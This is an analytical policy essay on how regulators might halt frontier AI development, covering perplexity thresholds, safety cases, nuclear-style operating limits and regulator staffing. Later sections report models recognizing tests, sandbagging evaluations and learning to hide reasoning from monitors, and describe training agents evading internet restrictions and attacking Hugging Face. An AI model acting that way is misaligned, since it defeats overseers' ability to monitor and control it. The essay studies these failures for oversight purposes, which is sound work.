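Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The evaluation group METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks matters as much as twelve weeks did in 2025. But this comparison overstates the delay, because only the big training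 run stopped while the rest of the research continued.

Anthropic also plans to test a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve later models. During the wait, it may use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model before it helps design another. Two weeks is too short for a study like Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological weapons.

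### OpenAI's successive thresholds

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a proposal by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argued for limits on how much smarter AI becomes than people, even if developers align it perfectly, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

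They also proposed that developers pass successive capability thresholds only after "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Anthropic's draft puts it on the government.

OpenAI would focus the first threshold on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now do this partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI acknowledges that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Monitorability is a sensible place to start because a developer that can't see what its model is doing will have trouble showing that any other safeguard works.

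OpenAI refers to shared standards and a commitment that every frontier lab should be willing to make, but it does not say who would decide whether a developer had demonstrated enough, or what would happen to one that went ahead anyway. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman has linked the idea to the voluntary White House Accord, under which companies agreed to develop standards. The proposal has the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, which is that without enforcement, a developer that stops at a threshold has no assurance that its competitors will stop too.

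### Perplexity as a threshold

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Researchers then look at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

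Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a log-perplexity of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower score means better predictions.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this measure on November 22. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's scores on a fixed sample of its code that the company keeps out of training. The table shows the abilities that emerged as the score fell, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

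| Log-perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet known |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means perplexity dropped from about 2.7 to 2.1. That small improvement in prediction separated a model that could chat from one that could solve open problems in mathematics.

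Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as finding a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought. He considers this urgent because AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If developers set a limit of 0.70, a company whose training run reached that score would stop until it could meet the monitoring requirement, even if it had not found a specific danger. That could be valuable because Pachocki concedes that OpenAI does not know which abilities will emerge next and may not be testing for them.

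A compute threshold misses more models as training methods improve. A perplexity limit has an advantage here because perplexity measures what the training has achieved. A developer can also check it repeatedly during a run, which would make it easier to stop partway.

Pachocki listed four difficulties, which Mint's *Explained* sets out:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures, so their scores are hard to compare.
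- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It ignores progress after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger jumps in ability.

The most damaging flaw for a legal threshold is that perplexity does not account for later training. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress. OpenAI therefore proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and the limit might depend heavily on those.

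Microsoft's AI chief has said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A regulator may be able to solve this by keeping a secret set of text and adjusting for the different ways models divide text into tokens. The unknown floor is a harder problem, because a regulator could not tell whether moving a limit from 0.70 to 0.68 was a minor concession or a dangerous one. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not propose a number or a date for the first limit.

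### The case that conditional halts are too weak

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The sponsors reject letting companies continue once their safeguards are good enough. TechSpot reports that developers who broke the rules could go to prison for 20 years.

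The pause would apply without any test of a particular model and would end only after the federal government had regulated the industry. A company could not end it by improving its own safeguards. The permanent ban contains no condition for resuming. Sanders compared AI development to racing toward a cliff, where a driver should brake rather than ease off the gas.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, make the best case for this approach. They argue that regulating one model at a time will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model may later pose. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that a company would then continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, Amodei's fifth principle could make matters worse by reassuring the public. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing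 Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

Their argument is strong against any halt that depends on testing. But the permanent ban would also require tests, because somebody has to decide when a system surpasses human abilities, and today's models already do so in some fields but not in others. The temporary pause largely avoids this problem, since officials could enforce it by checking computing power rather than what a model can do. Its main disadvantage is that it would also stop safe models.

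Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If so, his disagreement with Sanders is largely about China and could change with diplomacy. Otherwise, it rests on his confidence that companies can build AI safely, which Mowshowitz doesn't think he has justified.

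### The White House Accord

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

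The administration's argument is mainly about China. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A voluntary accord also avoids the need to write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months, and the companies could begin without waiting for Congress.

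Competition with China is a serious objection to a law that would stop American companies for years. It is a weaker objection to a halt of a few weeks, but a halt of many months could use up the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to 12 months. He would protect that lead by blocking exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off China's remote access to data centers. He has urged Congress to add three export-control and chip-security bills to the annual defense bill: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

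The Accord's flexibility is also its weakness. Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that a single company could endanger the public by backing out of its voluntary commitments. The company most likely to back out is one whose safeguards have fallen behind, because it has the most to lose by stopping.

### Whether federal law should displace state law

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning that a federal law displaces them. States can still impose stricter rules if the federal law sets only a minimum standard. If it sets a maximum, a weak federal halt requirement would prevent California or New York from adopting a stronger one.

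In 2025, supporters of preemption tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone can't repeal a state law.

The debate then shifted to what states should get in return. According to Restrepo, Congress was focused in July 2026 on whether to set one national standard and whether it should override state laws. Supporters of a single standard want to spare companies from following several sets of rules for the same model. Their concern is partly justified, since New York has its own reporting deadline. But the three state laws are already very similar, and Illinois can accept compliance with a suitable federal law, so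 states can reduce the duplication without Congress forcing them to.

Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. Depending on the wording, this could displace parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. States might then no longer be able to enforce the promises in a company's framework, and the federal government could stop a model only if a catastrophe was near.

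Amodei takes nearly the opposite position in his essay, writing that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposes letting compliance with AI laws protect companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, and would accept preemption of state rules on frontier models only for the specific subjects that a federal law covers. He is more open to preemption on matters such as deepfakes and content labels.

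The question remained unsettled at the end of November 2026. Lotz reported growing calls for restrictions on AI development and expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, after Democratic gains in the midterm elections. A bill that lets the government block models would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto, unless he let it become law unsigned.

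## How a regulator could judge whether safeguards are adequate

Even if Congress gave an agency the power to block a model, the agency would still have to judge whether the model's safeguards were adequate. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have so far come up with four tests.

| Test | Evidence that decides it | Who has to prove the case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care (SB 1047) | The developer's protocol, records and conduct, compared with those of its competitors | The Attorney General, in court | A careless industry sets a low standard, and nobody can predict the ruling |
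| Acceptance criteria set by the developer (EU Code) | Test results and risk estimates, measured against the developer's own limits | The developer must justify its decision to the AI Office, but the Commission must establish a breach before it can fine | The limits are lenient, or too vague to exceed |
| Compliance with a published framework (SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, Illinois) | The framework's wording and the company's records | The Attorney General | A company complies fully with a weak framework |
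| A government or licensed test (several federal proposals) | The evaluator's own results | It depends on the statute | The test misses the danger, or the evaluator lacks skill, access or independence |

The second and third tests both depend on what the company wrote. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation. The framework sets no numerical limit that an official could cite if they thought the remaining risk was too high.

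The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was when Anthropic's biology tests could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous. In such cases, the company must wait for better evidence if it has to prove safety, but can go ahead if the government has to prove danger.

### From a tolerable risk to a number of tests

All four tests would be easier to apply if someone first said how much risk is tolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler and colleagues, says that AI companies do not seem to set such limits. When companies have said which models are too risky to release, they have described what the model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. The paper draws on other industries to separate two uses of a risk threshold. A company can base its decision directly on whether a model's estimated risk exceeds the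 threshold. Or the threshold can influence the decision indirectly, such as by helping a regulator choose how strong a safeguard must be.

An illustrative example shows how the indirect use might work. None of its figures is an estimate of the real risk. Suppose people make 200 serious attempts a year to get a model's help with a mass-casualty weapon, and each attempt that the safeguards fail to block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. With no safeguards, the expected number of catastrophes is:

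200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years

If the regulator will tolerate no more than 0.001 a year, the share of attempts that the safeguards may let through is:

0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

That is one attempt a year. To check whether a company meets this limit, testers can attack the safeguards and count their successes. If the safeguards let through 0.5 percent of attacks, the probability that *n* independent attacks all fail is 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent when *n* reaches 598. After about 600 attacks without a success, the regulator can say with 95 percent confidence that the safeguards let through less than 0.5 percent. If one attack succeeds, the testers need about 950 attacks in total to support the same conclusion, and if two succeed, they need about 1,260.

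In the same example, the burden of proof could decide whether the model is stopped. Suppose testers have made only 100 attacks and all have failed. At the same level of confidence, the safeguards might still let through as many as 3 percent of attacks. A developer that had to prove it met the 0.5 percent limit could not do so, and the model would be stopped. But if the regulator had to prove that the developer exceeded the limit, the model would be cleared, because the regulator would have no successful attack to show the judge.

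An attack here means one determined person's whole effort to get past the safeguards, which could include thousands of questions. If a realistic attack takes a skilled tester 40 hours, 600 attacks would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's work. A company that promised 200 hours of outside testing in its framework would get five attacks. If all five failed, the safeguards might still let through up to 45 percent of such attacks.

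Using several layers of safeguards could reduce the amount of testing needed. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, covers five practices: filtering the training data, further training to change the model's behavior, monitoring, controlling access, and evaluating the model before release. Suppose a model's own refusals let through 7 percent of attacks, and a separate monitor lets through 7 percent of those. Together they let through 0.49 percent. Testers can support a 7 percent limit for each layer with only about 42 attacks if the layer blocks them all, so 84 attacks seem to give the same assurance as 600 attacks on the combined system.

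A second layer of safeguards adds little if it has the same weakness as the first. For example, a user who disguises a question about a pathogen as a question about a vaccine may fool both the model and the monitor. A regulator would have to attack the layers together to find out whether they share a weakness.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The calculation assumes that real attacks resemble the test attacks and are independent of each other, but real attackers learn from each other. Suppose that halfway through the year somebody posts a working trick online, and the remaining 100 attackers all use it. The expected number of catastrophes from those attacks alone is 0.1, or 100 times the limit, even though the testers did their work honestly. If the company notices and closes the gap after two attacks, the expected number is 0.002. How quickly a company repairs its safeguards can therefore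 matter as much as how well they work at release, but a test before release doesn't measure the speed of repairs.

Testers can also try different attacks from the ones real attackers would use. A team of English-speaking software engineers may never try what a biologist would try in another language. Testing 600 rewordings of ten basic tricks is also closer to running ten independent tests than 600. If safeguards block all the attacks in ten independent tests, they could still let through as many as 26 percent of attacks.

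The inputs are also uncertain, because nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a model, or how many of those who get its help would cause a catastrophe. If both guesses in the example are ten times too low, the permitted share falls from 0.5 percent to 0.005 percent, and the number of test attacks needed rises to about 60,000. A risk threshold is useful for checking whether a proposed safeguard is roughly strong enough, but it would be a poor way to settle a close case in court.

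Tests are much better at showing that safeguards are inadequate than that they are adequate. Safeguards that met the 0.5 percent limit would let through two or more of the first 20 attacks less than 1 percent of the time, so a regulator that saw two succeed would have strong grounds for a halt. If all 20 failed, it would have only weak grounds for allowing a release.

### Models that recognize tests

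Some of the dangers a safety framework covers come from the model's own conduct rather than from misuse. Another problem in testing for these dangers is that the model may recognize the test and behave differently. By 2025, researchers had reported that frontier models could often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers track whether their models do this and set limits at which work stops, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

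Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2 percent of its real tasks, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers will see the forbidden action in only 0.2 percent of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise, but no closer to 2 percent. A model could also deliberately do badly on a biology test and stay below the capability threshold that triggers the duty to add safeguards.

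Tests can also miss behavior that a model makes no effort to hide. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behavior that the company's existing evaluations missed in a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior, and that test conditions will never perfectly match real use. It paused the model, built new evaluations from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole task.

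To check the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI took the cases from failures it already knew about and graded the misses itself. A regulator would want someone outside the company to choose the cases and grade the misses.

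OpenAI's answer is to combine tests before release with limited, closely watched use. This is sensible but awkward for a law that forbids use until the safeguards are adequate, because some of the evidence comes only from use. A statute could address this by approving use in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a staged process inside the company, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

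A regulator can't assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work on its successor. OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The company has also found more capable models harder to monitor, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

If an automated grader sees a model's reasoning during training and penalizes the model for bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them out. OpenAI recommends hiding the reasoning from such graders. An inspector could check the training setup to see whether a developer had done this, which is much easier than judging whether the model has learned to conceal anything.

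### What a safety case adds

No single test can establish that a model's safeguards are adequate, so a regulator needs a way to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a report called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate under particular conditions. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues think they could help with both self-regulation by companies and regulation by governments. A law that required developers to make a convincing safety case would put the burden of proof on them.

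On September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

The fullest account of the process is Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The training team's case must cover how the team trains the model to behave, keeps it inside its test environment and monitors it. A colleague from another team then writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the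 chief scientist, review the result, and any of them can veto the run.

Two of the guidelines call for pausing runs. Under the first, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. Under the second, a company that discovers something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

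Suppose a developer's safety case claims that a training run will not lead to an attack on outside computers. The developer argues that the model cannot reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if it did, and that staff would then stop the run in time. A regulator would want to check at least the following:

- **Scope.** The case must cover the activity in question. OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and not to internal or external deployment, so a case that followed them would not justify letting the same model write the company's software.
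- **Evidence for each step.** Inspectors could try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. They could also trigger a false alert at three in the morning and time the response.
- **Shared weaknesses.** A model that broke into the company's network might also be able to switch off the monitor, in which case the second and third steps would fail along with the first.
- **Omissions.** The dissent would be a good place to start, along with a record of how the training team answered it.
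- **Changes.** The developer should list the discoveries that would invalidate the case and show that it can pause the run when it makes one.

OpenAI's guidelines would make some of this checking possible, because they call for tamper-proof records of the model's actions and for auditors to have enough access to verify the safety case. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the veto to the board and to technical staff. He thinks the full list would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice but would still not amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on a list of risks, with good reason, since a company can address every listed risk and still miss one that nobody thought of.

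*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on safety assurance in other industries and calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. A long, orderly document can look rigorous even when its central claim rests on one weak test, which is a reason for regulators to hire people who have reviewed safety cases before, even if they know little about language models.

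A state might not be able to enforce OpenAI's training guidelines either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to cover both SB 53 and the EU AI Act, applies its risk process to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to those it uses internally. Unless OpenAI adds the guidelines to that document, California probably can't penalize the company for ignoring them.

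Outside reviewers have begun to examine parts of OpenAI's argument. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Another group, Transluce, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

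Apollo's four claims are close to what a regulator would look for in a safety case. But Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask for confidential evidence to be removed, though not just because a finding is unfavorable. A regulator with a legal right of access would not have to negotiate such terms. It could also begin by asking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz points out none of the four reviews covers.

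### How far the comparison with nuclear reactors holds

Nuclear regulators settle most safety questions before a reactor starts. The plant's owner works out the conditions under which the plant is safe in a safety analysis, and technical specifications keep the plant within those conditions. In an example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), if the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications set the limit at 1,325. Once the NRC approves the specifications, they become an attachment to the plant's operating license.

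The relevant regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, requires the specifications to include "limiting conditions for operation", the lowest levels of equipment performance at which the plant can operate safely. When a reactor does not meet one of these conditions, the operator must shut it down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit, until the reactor meets the condition again (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations).

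The regulation is stricter about "safety limits", which protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) gives the operator no alternative to shutting down. The operator must also notify the NRC and record the cause, and may not restart until the NRC authorizes it.

The specifications set deadlines too. At one plant whose specifications the NRC has published, operators who can't satisfy a condition must generally begin a hot shutdown immediately. They then have 36 hours to reach a cold shutdown, unless they have taken corrective measures that allow the plant to keep running. The NRC explains in a notice on maintenance that operators must also act within a set time when a safety system loses its backup, even if the main equipment still works.

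This is a complete example of a requirement to stop when safeguards are inadequate. The trigger is a measurement, so the NRC does not have to prove that an accident is near, and the operator can't avoid stopping by arguing that the plant is probably safe. Under Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, the government would have to show that a catastrophe was near even if the company's safeguards were missing.

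An AI regulator could write similar conditions for a training run. It might require that the model have no live internet access, that a monitor cover every agent, and that a person answer each high-priority alert within 15 minutes. If the company did not meet one of these conditions, the run would pause until it did. OpenAI's automatic pause for unanswered alerts is already very similar, but OpenAI chose the time limit and can change it.

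The comparison is weaker on what the limits should be. Engineers understand how pressure damages a pipe, so they can explain why a pressure of 1,325 is safe and a much higher one is not. Nobody can yet say how much more dangerous a training run becomes if its monitor misses 5 percent of bad actions instead of 2 percent.

Nuclear regulators also have much better records of failure. In a study of whether a plant with damaged safety equipment should shut down or keep running, the NRC had data on 39 losses of feedwater (the water that a plant turns into steam) in 66 reactor-years, or about 0.58 a year. It needed such figures because shutting down can set off the kind of disturbance that the damaged equipment is supposed to handle. AI developers have no comparable records for most of the harms that worry lawmakers, and a few months of incidents would not provide them, because each new model may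 fail in new ways. An AI model, unlike a reactor, may also behave differently when it is being inspected.

AI development is easier to stop safely than a nuclear reactor. A reactor produces heat long after the operator shuts it down, whereas a company can pause a training run by stopping the computers, which costs money but rarely creates a physical danger. However, a developer can no longer shut down a model once somebody has stolen or published its weights.

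The nuclear method therefore suits containment, protection against theft, and monitoring, where a regulator can specify a condition and check whether it is met. It is not yet suited to judging whether a model can design a pathogen, because no test measures that ability as directly as a gauge measures pressure.

### Rules, principles and who writes them

Safeguard requirements can be specific rules, such as a 15-minute limit on answering alerts, or broad principles, such as a duty to take reasonable care. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, considers how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it. The paper applies these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security for model weights and the if-then commitments described earlier. Considering each practice separately is more useful than debating whether all AI regulation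 should be flexible or strict.

With the 15-minute rule, the company knows exactly what to do, and an official can check the log. But the company might comply by paying somebody to click "acknowledge" on every alert without reading it. A principle requiring effective monitoring would prohibit this, but the official would then need enough expertise to show that the monitoring was ineffective. Rules also go out of date, and a time limit adequate for this year's models may be far too long for next year's.

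Recent proposals disagree about who should write the requirements. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would assign the task to the government's standards, energy, defense, intelligence and health agencies. They would define hazard levels for AI within six months and set the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners would then check the safeguards from inside the companies. Companies would no longer set the standard themselves, but six months is very little time for a task Anthropic struggled with for more than two years.

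Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work out good practice with developers rather than impose requirements, though that practice could later become formal technical standards.

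Companies may set standards before regulators do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. They know their models best, but they have an obvious interest in standards they already meet. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a lab's own assessment is enough to decide whether a model is safe to use in building its successor. He is generally wary of new regulation but thinks concrete security requirements for training make sense.

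A law could reasonably set specific rules now for isolation from the internet, record-keeping, protection against theft and responses to alerts. For dangerous capabilities, it could instead require a safety case that satisfies an expert regulator, and replace parts of the regulator's judgment with rules as measurement improves. Elected officials should set the tolerable level of risk themselves, because how many deaths a society will risk for the benefits of AI is not a technical question.

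### Whether regulators have the people to do it

Few agencies have many people who can apply such a principle. In August 2026 the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Carrying out the 600 attacks in the earlier example would occupy a third of them for a year, to test one risk from one model. The office can bring in outside evaluators or use AI models to generate attacks cheaply, but automated attacks may all resemble one another and so provide less evidence than the same number of varied attacks.

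The main federal testing body in the United States is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It lacks money and authority more than talent. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally obliged to listen to them.

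The administration's decisions show that the center has little influence. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and others, and the center's evaluations had little effect on it. A government can evidently block a model without determining whether its safeguards are adequate.

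The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported. A bill sponsored by Representative Obernolte would give it $20 million a year, though he believes it needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center could use more money and said the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. Britain's institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff.

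The testers' independence is another difficulty. The Information reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If the president's advisers supervise the testers, a company whose model fails may suspect a political motive, and so may the public when a favored company's model passes.

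The states are starting with less capacity to judge safeguards. California still needs the stronger evaluation system that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call for, New York's new center can't examine unreleased models, and Illinois has left most of the technical work to private auditors.

Private testers could make up some of the shortage. Lorica warns against copying credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities while the banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings. He prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards and has long experience of how they fail. As with the Illinois auditors, who chose and paid the testers would still matter.

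Regulators could also share the work of testing. Officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany all need to know whether the same few models are safe, and one well-equipped public tester could answer much of that question for all of them. Britain's institute already does some of this without any regulatory powers. In their published reports on recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic both list vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from the American center. The American center would have to start publishing its results again to play the same role.

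## Whether the laws could stop a developer in time

A regulator that can recognize inadequate safeguards still has to find out about them and act before they fail. The table applies the six questions to the main laws and proposals. It leaves out California's two laws on auditors, which cannot stop a model, and the FRONTIER Act, which would work much like SB 53.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Safeguard required | Who decides | What stops | What lets it resume | After a breach |
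|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonable care and appropriate safeguards | The developer, then a court | Use and release, except training and testing | The risk is no longer unreasonable | Fine tied to computing cost; injunction |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 (repealed) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Appropriate safeguards | The developer, then a court | Use and release, except training and testing | The risk is no longer unreasonable | Up to $10 million, then $30 million; injunction |
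| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk is unacceptable, or soon will be | Enough to meet the developer's acceptance criteria | The developer | Development, use and release | The developer finds the risk acceptable | No fine for breaking the Code alone |
| EU AI Act | Serious concern about systemic risk | Whatever the Commission requires | The Commission | Supply in the EU | No set test | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
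| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Set by the developer's framework | Set by the framework | The developer, then a court | Set by the framework | Set by the framework | Up to $1 million; up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer has not taken part in federal testing | None | The Department of Energy | Release | The developer takes part | At least $1 million a day |
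| Anthropic's draft bill | A catastrophe is near | None specified | A federal judge | Release or use | Presumably up to the judge | A court order |
| Amodei's principles | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold without matching safeguards | The standard for that threshold | Government authorities | Training, internal use or release | Presumably, the developer meets the standard | Not specified |
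| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None; the pause covers all advanced development | Federal regulation of the industry | Congress | Advanced AI development | Regulations are in place | Up to 20 years in prison |

Under the enacted state laws, the developer answers four of the six questions in its own framework. OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026 and published its reasons, which gives some idea of what the other approaches would have added.

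### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents found unauthorized ways to reach the internet and communicate with each other during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to May 12. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. They fixed the immediate problem and restarted the company's hacking tests.

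Agents in those tests then broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) dates the start of the attack to July 11 and reports that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's security team received an alert on July 19, connected its agents to the attack the next day and told the public on July 21.

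OpenAI describes its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused work again after September 20, when an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident | OpenAI decided case by case which could resume; many workloads were still paused on August 18 |
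| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | For two weeks after the July incident | It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | It restarted the run on August 28 |
| Training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models | September | It resumed on October 1, but said it would not resume training the model involved |

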